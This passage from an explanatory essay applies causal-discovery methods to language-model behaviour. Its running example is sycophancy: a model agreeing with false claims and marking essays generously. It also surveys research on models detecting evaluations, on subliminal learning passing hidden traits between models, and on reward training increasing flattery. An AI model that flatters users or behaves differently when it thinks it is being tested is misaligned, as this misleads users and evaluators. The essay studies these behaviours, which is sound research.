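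All three methods scored low on the 14 benchmark data sets, which mix real and partly simulated data. Only 698 of the 37,074 pairs (1.9%) were confounded, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false flags than true ones. On average, FoundCause flagged 19% of the pairs and caught 34% of the confounded ones, but only about 6% of its flags were correct. Its lead came from two data sets. Without them, its average F1 was 0.031, the lowest of the three.

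A rule that flagged every pair would be useless, but it would have a higher average F1 on the 14 data sets than any of the three methods, at about 0.10 based on the numbers of confounded pairs that Blöbaum and colleagues report. The methods do pick up some information. When the researchers ranked the pairs by each method's score instead of using its flags, the average precision was 0.128 for CDFM and 0.115 for FoundCause, while a random ranking would get about 0.05.

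It is also unclear whether a flag indicates that the common cause is hidden. When Blöbaum and colleagues reran FoundCause and FCI on the complete tables, which included the common causes, both methods flagged almost the same share of pairs, with almost the same recall. A flag therefore means at most that two variables share a common cause, which may be one of the measured variables.

Finding the direction of causation is easier than detecting a hidden common cause. On 102 real pairs from the collection started by Mooij and colleagues, FoundCause identified the right direction for 76.5%, or 68.4% when pairs from the same source were given less weight. The best specialised method, SLOPPY, reached 69.8% on the weighted measure. In 2014, the original additive-noise method was right for 63 ± 10% of the pairs, so progress has been modest.

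Performance also depends on how the data were collected. Randomly deleting 30% of the values in some columns, or across the table, lowered FoundCause's F1 for finding direct links from 0.531 to 0.434. When the deletions instead depended on the values of other variables, its F1 fell to 0.341, a larger drop than for any other method in the comparison. CDFM's score hardly changed in either case, so not all trained networks have this weakness.

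More computing power alone may not solve these problems. Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a better algorithm does not necessarily make more of the causal structure identifiable. If two structures produce the same distribution, a network can only rank them by how common each was in its training data. Blöbaum and colleagues likewise describe training data as a prior, meaning a set of assumptions about which structures are likely.

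### Using changes in variance

Another approach is to collect more informative data. If the variance of the noise in one variable changes across groups, a form of heteroscedasticity, this can help to separate a direct effect from a hidden common cause. *Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding* (Zou, Li and Lin, 2026) applies this idea to linear models.

Suppose that Y₁ has a direct effect of 0.4 on Y₂, and that a hidden variable also influences both. We measure them in two groups of people, who differ in a gene variant:

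| | Without the variant | With the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of Y₁ | 1 | 3 |
| Covariance due to the direct effect | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Covariance due to the hidden common cause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Observed covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The analyst sees only the first and last rows. The variance of Y₁ rises by 2 and the covariance by 0.8, so the direct effect must be 0.8/2 = 0.4. That effect accounts for 0.4 of the covariance in the first group, and the remaining 0.5 comes from the hidden common cause. If there were no direct effect, the covariance would be the same in both groups. Unlike CAN or the purity test, this calculation can measure both influences when both are present.

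The example takes the direction of causation as given. Zou and colleagues' method can also find the direction, but this requires at least as many auxiliary variables, like the gene variant here, as studied variables. The noise variance of each studied variable must respond to the auxiliary variables in a distinct way. The studied variables must not influence the auxiliary variables, but the auxiliary variables may influence the studied variables directly. Many older methods forbid such direct influence for most or all auxiliary variables.

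The method also assumes that the hidden common cause contributes the same covariance whatever the values of the auxiliary variables. If the hidden variable varied more among people with the gene variant, that alone could raise the covariance from 0.9 to 1.7, and the analyst would mistake the increase for a direct effect. Zou and colleagues show how to check from the data whether the noise variances respond distinctly enough to the auxiliary variables, but the check relies on the same assumption.

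### Using several environments

*Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane, 2026) presents LinADMG, a method that uses data from several environments, such as different populations or experimental conditions. It assumes that the relationships are linear and that the direct effects are the same in every environment, but that the noise distribution differs between environments.

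LinADMG uses these changes to work out how the noise terms combine to produce the measured variables. If there are no causal loops, this determines all the direct effects. The method then subtracts the direct effects from the data, leaving one noise term for each variable. If two of these terms are dependent, it infers a hidden common cause. It can therefore also handle a pair in which one variable influences the other and a third influences both.

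With unlimited data and correct assumptions, LinADMG never reports a hidden common cause that does not exist, but it can miss one if the effects of several hidden causes cancel out. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, and the noise terms of two measured variables are U₁ + U₂ and U₁ − U₂. The measured variables share two hidden causes, but their noise terms are independent, so LinADMG does not detect a common cause. Xu and colleagues have to assume that such cancellations do not occur.

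How much the environments must differ depends on the technique for recovering the noise. One technique assumes that each environment only rescales the noise terms, and its conditions require at least 5 environments for two variables and 715 for ten. Another can work with two environments and does not need labels showing which environment each data point came from. But it requires the noise terms to be independent Gaussians within each environment, so the hidden common cause it can detect is the environment itself. Xu and colleagues tested LinADMG on simulated and partly simulated data, where they could ensure that the relationships were linear and the noise varied enough.

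## What could act as a hidden common cause in an AI system?

All the statistical methods so far start from a table in which each row is one case, such as a weather station, a plant or a car. With a language model, the researcher has to decide whether a row is a conversation, a model, one stage of a model's training or something else. A variable can explain why two behaviours vary together only if it differs from row to row, so this choice determines which hidden drivers a correlation could reveal.

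Reliability studies often treat a single model as a population of responses to varied prompts, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models. Other researchers treat each model as one respondent. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores. Such analyses assume a sample from some population, but *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that even defining that population is hard when the respondents are language models.

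The choice also determines the sample size. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire that 25 models each answered 30 times. Repeated runs of one model are not independent, so the analysis weighted each model's runs to count as one respondent, giving a sample size of 25 instead of 750.

### Why a constant objective cannot explain a correlation

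A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe this process as a structural causal model. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, add a variable for the model itself:

Dᵢ := f(Sᵢ₋₁, M) and Tᵢ := g(Dᵢ, Uᵢ).

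Sᵢ₋₁ is the text so far, and M is the model's architecture and weights. Together they determine Dᵢ, a probability for every possible next token. The sampler, g, then uses the random noise Uᵢ to pick the token Tᵢ, which is added to the text. The model, the prompt and the noise are independent of one another. do(M = m) means generating the text with model m while keeping the prompt and the noise the same.

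An objective acquired in training is part of M, because training acts on the weights. M is constant across conversations with one fixed model, so it has zero covariance with everything. Suppose training made a model seek approval so strongly that it agrees with every false claim and marks every essay generously. The objective causes both behaviours, and removing it might end both. But neither behaviour varies across conversations, so the two are not correlated.

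If the two behaviours vary together, something other than the objective must be varying. For example, the model might flatter only users who sound proud of their work. The users' tone then causes the variation, while the objective is part of the mechanism that makes the model respond to a proud tone with flattery. The correlation is consistent with such an objective, but a model that merely imitates how people reply to proud authors would also produce it.

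### Internal states that vary with the prompt

A prompt can also put the model into an internal state that influences several behaviours. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns of activity in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as "afraid" and "calm". In one test, a user reported having taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers varied only the number of milligrams, from safe to dangerous. The patterns, measured just before the model's reply, changed with the dose. The researchers also altered such patterns directly and found that this affected sycophancy and other behaviours.

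Another candidate is the persona the model has adopted. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play up to 275 roles, and found that the resulting internal states differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' default assistant persona. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models near this default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it as a conversation went on. A model may also represent whether a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering this signal changed a model's results on three tasks, while random changes had no effect.

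All of these states can differ between conversations, so unlike a fixed objective, they can act as hidden common causes. But the model does not carry them from one conversation to the next. Chatzi and colleagues describe current models as stateless because only the text connects one step of generation to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state stored in persistent neural activity. The model computes each state from its context, so a state that precedes the first answer is a step between the prompt and the two behaviours.

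### Two answers from separate contexts

In the running example, X is how much the model agrees with a false claim and Y is how generously it marks an essay. Suppose the researcher now measures X and Y in separate contexts that begin with the same opening, q, in which a user introduces themselves. One context then continues with the false claim and the other with the essay. The claim and the essay are the same for every opening.

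With fixed weights, X depends only on q and the noise in its own context, and the same is true of Y. If the sampler draws the noise independently, then X and Y are independent for any given opening:

P(x, y | q) = P(x | q) P(y | q).

Averaging over the openings gives

P(x, y) = Σ P(q) P(x | q) P(y | q),

where the sum runs over all values of q. Neither context contains the other's answer, so neither answer can have influenced the other. This design excludes direct causation without any assumption about additive noise or the shape of a function.

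The opening is a complete common cause, and it isn't hidden, because the researcher can read it and rerun it as often as necessary. We therefore know in advance that any correlation comes from the openings, and the question becomes which of their features matter. A summary of the opening, such as the user's tone, screens off the dependence if X and Y are independent among openings with the same summary.

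Suppose there are four equally common kinds of opening, and that agreement and generosity are each either present or absent:

| The user sounds | Chance of agreement | Chance of a generous mark |
|---|---|---|
| Neither proud nor distressed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distressed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Proud | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Proud and distressed | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The covariance of X and Y is 0.05 across all the openings, but 0.01 among those that sound proud and 0.01 among those that don't. Pride therefore accounts for four-fifths of the dependence, and pride and distress together account for all of it. A single internal state with a different strength for each kind of opening would also account for all of it.

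Passing this test is weak evidence that a state drives both behaviours. A summary that determines only the chance of agreement will also screen off the dependence, even if it leaves out most of what affects the marking. Once we know that chance, X is like the toss of a coin with known odds, so Y doesn't help predict it. This resembles the trivial solution that Que and colleagues pointed out, where a copy of one variable passes as the hidden common cause. To find out whether a state influences both behaviours, we have to change it, as researchers have done in experiments on internal states.

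The derivation also requires the noise to be independent, and a researcher can accidentally violate this by using the same random seed for both contexts. Suppose agreement and a generous mark each have a probability of 0.6, and the sampler produces each one when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. With separate random numbers, X and Y are both present or both absent in 52% of runs. If the seed is shared, the numbers are identical and X and Y always match. Corvelo Benz and colleagues share the noise on purpose when they compare models, so that chance doesn't favour one model over another, and they needed up to 75% fewer samples as a result.

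Server load may be another, probably smaller, leak. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines, which found that the number of requests a server processes together can change a model's output. Two requests sent at the same moment might therefore share some of this variation. X and Y should be independent when a single opening is rerun many times, so dependence between them would reveal a leak.

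### Two answers from one context

When both answers come from the same conversation, the first is part of the context for the second. Let q now stand for everything the user writes, and suppose that the researcher scripts it in advance. Then

P(x, y) = Σ P(q) P(x | q) P(y | q, x).

The script can influence both answers, perhaps through an internal state, and the first answer can influence the second but not the reverse.

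A common cause in the training data can become direct causation in the model. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. In these records, the location of the prize determines both the expert's choice and the outcome, so every choice leads to a prize. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it will predict a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

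The same could happen with flattery. In human writing, people who agree too readily may also give generous marks, because an agreeable temperament causes both. A model trained to predict such text may have no lasting temperament, but once its context contains an agreeing answer, a generous mark becomes more likely. Changing that answer would then change the mark, even though agreeing did not cause the people in the training data to mark generously.

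Running every script twice can help to separate the explanations. Call the results of the two runs X₁, Y₁ and X₂, Y₂. The runs have independent noise, so X₁ and Y₂ can be correlated only because of differences between scripts. X₁ and Y₁ come from the same run, so they can also be correlated because the first answer influenced the mark. The difference,

Cov(X₁, Y₁) − Cov(X₁, Y₂),

is the average covariance of X and Y when the script is held fixed. If it isn't zero, something in the text of the first answer affects the mark.

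However, a correlation between X₁ and Y₂ does not establish a shared state. Suppose that the model agrees with probability 0.8 for half of the scripts and 0.2 for the rest, and that the mark matches the agreement with probability 0.9 and depends on nothing else. The covariance between agreement and mark is 0.20 within a run and 0.07 between runs of the same script, because some scripts tend to produce agreement and therefore generous marks. A researcher can look for a separate influence of the script by comparing marks across scripts only in runs where the model agreed. In this example, the average mark would not differ between scripts.

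Both comparisons have the same weakness, because "agreement" is a label for a whole paragraph of text. An answer that happens to begin with "What a great question!" may be more likely to go on to agree, and also more likely to lead to a generous mark. The phrase is then a common cause of X and Y, and it stays hidden if the researcher records only the labels. Agreeing might also evoke an approval-seeking state, which then affects the mark. That state would be an intermediate step, not a common cause, but neither these comparisons nor the purity test of Janzing, Sgouritsa and colleagues could tell the two apart. Experiments that replace the first answer can control its wording more closely.

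### Sampling models instead of conversations

Treating the objective as a variable requires a sample of models. Each row of the table then gives one model's average agreement and average generosity on the same set of prompts. If approval-seeking varies across models, the two averages should be correlated. But models also differ in size, training data and developer, and any of these could produce the correlation.

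Ancestry is a particular problem because developers make many models by further training an existing one, called the base model. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a common cause of all its descendants' capabilities. They analysed scores on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard of 4,576 models, and compared how scores varied among the descendants of each of the eight most popular base models. The main patterns of variation were almost the same for five of the base models but clearly different for the other three. A pattern found by pooling all the models might therefore be wrong for the descendants of some base models.

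Related models are also not independent data points. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are tempting. However, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

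Correlated errors can also overstate the evidence for common origins. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked probabilities uniformly at random would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

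Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry when its developer has not disclosed it. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts methods from genetics to build family trees from models' outputs. For five models of the Mistral family, the tree matched the published one exactly. Grouping related models would reduce the influence of ancestry but leave fewer independent cases.

A researcher could instead sample checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. These all have the same ancestry, and an objective may develop from one to the next. But the model's knowledge, fluency and style also develop during training, and quantities that all change over time will be correlated whether or not they are connected, as Venetian sea levels and London bread prices are.

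Training the same model several times from different random starting weights would give more independent cases, provided the weights really do differ. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a public set of models released as having different starting weights did not actually have them. The most informative approach is to intervene on the objective, by giving a particular objective to some copies of a model and comparing them with the others.

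### Other channels between outputs

Outputs from separate conversations can influence one another if something carries text between them. A chatbot with a memory feature may save notes from one conversation and read them in another. AI agents that work together may exchange messages or edit the same files. A user may also read the first answer and change their second message because of it. In each case, one answer affects the context of the other, so the derivation for separate contexts no longer applies. A researcher with complete records of each context can check whether this happened.

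Training is harder to check. When developers train one model on another's outputs, those outputs can affect everything the new model writes. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that this can transmit traits that seem unrelated to the training data. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), they instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on these sequences. The share of the student's answers that named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. Placing the numbers in the student's context without training on them had no such effect, so the preference was transmitted through changes to the student's weights.

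Cloud and colleagues found this transfer only when the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models, in either direction, for three animals. But in thousands of training runs with small models, Tang and colleagues did find transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. It was much weaker than between copies of the same model:

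| Teacher and student | Student runs with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

The channel therefore doesn't require common ancestry, but common ancestry makes it far stronger. When a study compares two models trained on the same teacher's outputs, the models may share a trait that nobody could find by reading the data.

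*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher's preference for one colour can also strengthen related preferences in the student, sometimes more than it strengthens the preference for that colour. The choice of teacher could therefore be a common cause of several behaviours across models trained on different data, though it is again constant within one trained model.

### Designs for the running example

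The possible explanations for a correlation between agreement and generous marking depend on how the researcher collects the data. The table assumes that no memory, messages or shared noise connect the runs:

| Data | Explanations left open | Explanations ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers from each of many users' conversations | The prompts and the states they evoke; the first answer; the user's reaction to it | The mark influencing the first answer |
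| Both answers from one script, rerun many times | The first answer, including its wording and any state it evokes | Differences between prompts |
| First answer from one run and mark from another, for many scripts | The scripts, including their effect on the mark through the first answer in its own run | The recorded first answer influencing the recorded mark |
| Answers from separate contexts, with many shared openings | The openings and the states they evoke | Either answer influencing the other |
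| Averages for many models, from separate contexts with the same prompts | Objectives, ancestry, training data, size and other differences between models | Differences between prompts; either answer influencing the other |
| Averages for checkpoints of one training run, from separate contexts with the same prompts | Objectives and anything else that changes during training | Differences in ancestry or between prompts; either answer influencing the other |

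Comparing designs can narrow the explanations further, but only if the designs differ in a single respect. Suppose the correlation is strong within conversations and disappears when the researcher moves the essay to a separate context. The first answer may have caused the correlation. But the move also removes the user's false claim from the context in which the model marks the essay, and that claim might have affected the mark. Pairing answers from two runs of the same script avoids this problem, because the claim stays in both contexts.

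## Which assumptions fail when the data come from a trained model?

Separate contexts and repeated runs can rule out some explanations for a correlation between two behaviours. A researcher might try to choose among the rest with the statistical tests, which need only the recorded values. These tests rely on assumptions that are plausible for altitude and temperature, where nobody has adjusted one to suit the other. Training adjusts a model to its inputs and to a reward, which can violate those assumptions and make a test give the wrong answer or, less harmfully, no answer.

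### Training can fit the cause to the mechanism

IGCI assumes that the values of the cause do not cluster where the function is steep or flat. Janzing and colleagues warn that this can fail "spectacularly" if a system can earn more reward by controlling the effect, because the cause may then shift over time towards values where the function is steep. They call this a fundamental limitation of their method. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward, is a process of this kind.

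Suppose that X is how flattering a model's reply is, Y is the user's rating, and the rating depends on nothing else. Both lie between 0 and 1. As in the earlier two-slope example, the function has slope 0.5 on the left half of the range and 1.5 on the right half. If half of the replies lie in each half, the average log slope is −0.14, and IGCI correctly infers that flattery causes the rating. Training for higher ratings then makes the replies more flattering, until 80% of them lie in the steep half. The average log slope becomes

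C(X → Y) = 0.2 × log 0.5 + 0.8 × log 1.5 ≈ +0.19,

so IGCI now infers that the rating causes the flattery. The arrow reverses once more than 63% of the replies lie in the steep half. Ignoring weak scores would not help, because +0.19 is further from zero than the correct score was.

The reversed arrow, from ratings to flattery, is partly right because ratings shaped the flattery during training. But after training, changing a rating does not change the reply that received it.

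Adaptation doesn't always make IGCI give the wrong answer. If the slopes were reversed, so that extra flattery earned less and less, the same training would put 80% of the replies in the flat half. The score would be −0.47, which gives the correct causal direction and is more than three times as far from zero as before. For an adapted system, the score therefore depends on the shape of the reward curve as well as the direction of causation.

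Training can also fit the function to its inputs. Suppose it makes f steep wherever inputs are common, which spreads the outputs evenly over their range and makes common inputs easier to tell apart. In the extreme case, f′(x) = p(x), and the score is

C(X → Y) = ∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

The score is the relative entropy of the inputs from the uniform distribution, which is never negative. With a uniform reference, IGCI would get the direction wrong for every distribution of inputs except the uniform one, where the score is zero.

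A weaker form of the independence assumption still holds after training. It requires only that the mechanism stay the same when the inputs change, which is true of any model with fixed weights because new prompts do not alter the weights. IGCI needs the stronger form, which requires that the input distribution contain no information about the mechanism.

This stronger form may hold again for the step from prompt to output if an evaluator chooses the prompts without regard to the model. Suppose X is now how proud the user sounds and Y is how strongly the model praises their work. If the evaluator spreads the prompts evenly over the range of X, IGCI's postulate holds exactly, regardless of how training shaped the function.

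This repair has limited use because the evaluator already knows the direction, having written the prompts before the model answered. The open question is usually about two outputs, such as whether the model agrees with a false claim and how it marks an essay. In that case, training has shaped both how often the model agrees and how its agreement affects the mark. Evaluators also often search for prompts that expose a weakness. If they look for prompts where a small change of wording flips the answer, they will select inputs from the steep parts of the function, so the prompts will depend on the model after all.

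### Are causes and mechanisms independent inside a network?

Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, tested a version of the assumption on networks that generate images. They treated the output of one layer as the cause and the next layer as the mechanism. An image consists of patterns at different spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail. For each frequency, let a be the power that reaches a layer, and b the factor by which the layer multiplies it. The researchers calculate the ratio

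ρ = average of ab / (average of a × average of b).

The ratio is 1 if a and b are uncorrelated across frequencies, much as IGCI's postulate holds if density and log slope are uncorrelated. *Group invariance principles for causal generative models* (2017) proposes this approach, which disturbs the relationship between cause and mechanism with random transformations and checks whether the original relationship looks typical.

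Suppose that at four frequencies a is 1, 1, 3 and 3, and b is 1, 3, 1 and 3. Then ρ = 4/(2 × 2) = 1. The final image depends only on the products of a and b, which are 1, 3, 3 and 9, so any other pair of layers with those products would generate the same images. In simple linear models, Besserve and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, drifts among these equivalent solutions until both layers contribute equally. In the example, a and b both become 1, 1.73, 1.73 and 3, which leaves the images unchanged but makes the two layers correlated and raises ρ to about 1.15.

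The results for a realistic network were more mixed. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder on photographs of faces. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns the numbers back into an image. The ratio was most often close to 1 in the decoder's layers but varied much more in the encoder's, especially in the layers that handle fine detail. This is what one would expect if the decoder runs from cause to effect and the encoder from effect to cause, so training does not always destroy the independence.

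Longer training did seem to weaken it. Stretching the features in one of the decoder's later layers distorted the images more as training went on. Adding a training step that pushed the ratio back towards 1 limited the increase in distortion. Anyone who controls the training could use such a step as a partial repair, but an outside evaluator could not.

These findings concern neighbouring layers of image generators, which are very different from two answers in a conversation. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) develops a more general theory, which defines independence between the mechanisms that generate the data and assumes little about the distribution of the hidden factors. It proves that the factors are identifiable under these independence conditions, even if different hidden values can produce the same output. Applying the theory to a language model would first require showing that training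 produces mechanisms that meet the conditions.

### Sampling a token does not add noise to the output

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a sampler then uses these scores to choose a token at random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes this choice as adding independent noise to each score and taking the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, each token wins with exactly the probability the model assigned it.

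Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. The scores can be the logarithms of these numbers, −0.51 and −0.92. If the noise is 0.2 for "yes" and 1.1 for "no", the totals are −0.31 and 0.18, and the model writes "no" because it has the higher total.

The noise is additive in the scores, but the text shows only which total was highest. With two options, the output is

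Y = 1 if f(X) + N > 0, and Y = 0 otherwise,

where f(X) is the difference between the two scores and N is the difference between the two noise terms. The post-nonlinear model cannot repair this, because it requires a one-to-one function of f(X) + N, whereas a threshold turns countless different values into the same output.

Gumbel noise is only one way to describe the sampler. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) points out that data alone cannot distinguish Gumbel noise from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. But no other description would make the noise additive in the output. If the noise were additive, changing the prompt could shift the distribution of Y but not change its shape. For a yes-or-no output, this is possible only if the probability of "yes" is the same for every prompt or the output is always certain. Otherwise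 the residuals depend on the prompt. If the probability of "yes" is 0.6, the residual is either 0.4 or −0.6, and if it is 0.9, the residual is either 0.1 or −0.9.

Averaging a behaviour over repeated runs gives a number that looks more suitable for these methods, but its noise still depends on the behaviour's true rate. If that rate is p, the observed rate over n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. With 20 runs, this is 0.0125 at a true rate of 0.5 and about 0.0024 at 0.95. An additive-noise test with enough data would therefore reject even the correct direction. A procedure that only compares the two directions would still choose one, but the assumption that justifies the choice would not hold. ICAN, the algorithm for fitting a hidden common cause, would probably find no model, as happened in the simulation where the noise depended on T.

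A variance-stabilising transform can reduce the problem. For rates, the usual choice is the arcsine of the square root, which makes the noise variance approximately 1/(4n) for n runs, whatever the true rate. The approximation is rough with 20 runs. Before the transform, the variance is about five times larger at a rate of 0.5 than at 0.95. Afterwards, it is about 1.5 times larger at 0.95 (0.020, compared with 0.013 at 0.5). With more runs, the transformed variances at the two rates get closer.

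Even with stable noise, the result of the rule for a confounder with additive noise (CAN) can depend on how many runs the researcher uses for each measurement. Suppose the researcher measures agreement and generous marking in separate contexts with shared openings, so that neither can influence the other. If they use 2,000 runs per opening for agreement and 20 for marking, the noise in the agreement rate will have roughly a hundredth of the variance of the noise in the marking rate. Under the rule, such unequal noise is a sign that agreement causes generous marking, at least if the agreement rate rises steadily with the hidden variable. Swapping the numbers of runs would reverse the inferred direction. The researcher can avoid this mistake by calculating the variance due to sampling and subtracting it from each noise variance before comparing them.

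Another option is to remove the sampler's noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. As Chatzi and colleagues explain, the probability concentrates on the most likely token as the temperature approaches zero, so the output then depends only on the text in the context. However, additive-noise methods can't find a direction in a noiseless one-to-one relationship, and IGCI needs each value of the effect to come from a single value of the cause, whereas many prompts lead to the same "yes". Any scatter that remains between two behaviours comes from other differences between prompts, and there is no reason to expect these to act as additive noise. Chatzi and colleagues also mention evidence that models perform worse when forced to produce tokens deterministically, so results obtained this way may not apply to ordinary use.

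Top-p sampling, a common compromise, can make the noise more uneven. It samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. A "yes" with probability 0.95 then becomes certain, while one with probability 0.85 remains random.

### Rewarded outputs are a selected sample

Suppose a model compliments the user in half of its replies and agrees with the user in half, and the two traits are independent. A filter then keeps only the replies with at least one of these traits. Among the kept replies, all of those without a compliment agree with the user, but only half of those with a compliment do, so the traits are now negatively related.

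Statisticians call this collider bias. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive its exact size. If traits A and B are independent before selection, with probabilities a and b, their covariance among the kept cases is

a(1 − a) b(1 − b) (k₁₁k₀₀ − k₁₀k₀₁) / K².

Here k₁₁ is the chance of keeping a case with both traits, k₀₀ a case with neither, and k₁₀ and k₀₁ a case with only A or only B. K is the overall share of cases that the filter keeps. The sign depends on how the two traits combine:

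| Filter | Kept with neither trait | Kept with one trait | Kept with both traits | Covariance after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either trait is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Each trait triples the chance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the combination helps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.06 |

Developers often use such filters in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies, a reward model scores them, and the developer trains the original model only on the best. *EvolveSearch* (2025) keeps only attempts whose reward reaches a fixed threshold. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, collected 600,000 reasoning examples and kept only correct responses. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) draws four attempts per question and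 filters them on three criteria, which leaves about a million examples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback selects more gradually. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, write its ideal result as

p₊(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where p(y) is the probability of a text y under the original model, r(y) is its reward, β controls how far the tuned model may move from the original, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A text's probability is thus multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

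Combining this formula with Nguyen and colleagues' result shows when training would link two independent traits. If each trait adds a fixed amount to the reward, it multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, as in the middle row of the table, and the traits stay independent. They become negatively related if the second trait earns less when the first is present, and positively related if it earns more. For a given reward, the relationship gets stronger as β gets smaller. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) similarly finds that the bias grows in proportion to how far the traits' joint effect on selection departs from multiplication.

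Tan and colleagues found that tuning a model in this way also links reward to probability. They measured a text's reward, r(y), and its probability under the original model, p(y). Both are calculated from the text, so neither can cause the other. Yet across large samples from a tuned model, a higher average reward went with a lower average log probability. This happens because the log of the tuned probability is, apart from a constant, log p(y) + r(y)/β, and its average is nearly the same in every large sample. A sample with a higher average reward must therefore have a lower average log p(y).

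Whether the link between compliments and agreement is causal depends on which outputs the analyst has. If the analyst sees only the replies that passed a filter, the link is not causal. Suppose the developer then trains a new model on those replies, and the analyst sees everything the new model writes. The new model will have learned that a reply without a compliment always agrees, while a reply with one agrees half of the time. If the compliment comes first, removing it from the context would make agreement certain. Selection in the training data has become direct causation in the model, and a common cause in the training data can become direct causation in the same way. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a related effect, in which choosing texts for a data set creates a link between gender and other features, and this link then affects how a model predicts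 gendered words.

The simplest fix is to keep the rejected outputs and analyse them too. If the selection was gradual and the analyst knows the reward and β, they can also undo it by giving each text a weight of exp(−r(y)/β). Reweighting can't undo a strict filter, because some combinations are missing from the data altogether.

For strict filters on continuous variables, Qiu, Montagna and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias*, offer another approach. Within the region that a filter keeps, it divides the density by a constant:

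p(x | kept) = p(x) / P(kept).

The log density therefore shifts by a constant, and its slopes stay the same. Residuals can change, because they measure distance from the average effect at each value of the cause, and the filter can shift that average by removing some cases. If the filter depends on both cause and effect, the noise becomes dependent on the cause, and a residual test rejects the true direction. Qiu and colleagues' method instead uses the curvature of the log density to work out how many independent noise sources affect each variable. A variable that causes nothing else has fewer of these sources than one that does.

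In simulations with five variables, the new method's F1 score for finding arrows fell from 0.90 without selection to 0.76 when a filter kept only 10% of the data. A similar method that uses residuals fell from 0.81 to 0.40. On real measurements of 11 proteins, the new method's score fell from 0.42 to 0.32. Qiu and colleagues say that the slopes are hard to estimate when the filter is severe, and that their method does not cover gradual selection. The method also assumes additive noise and no hidden common causes, so it cannot show whether a common cause or direct causation links two behaviours.

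### Several hidden states at once

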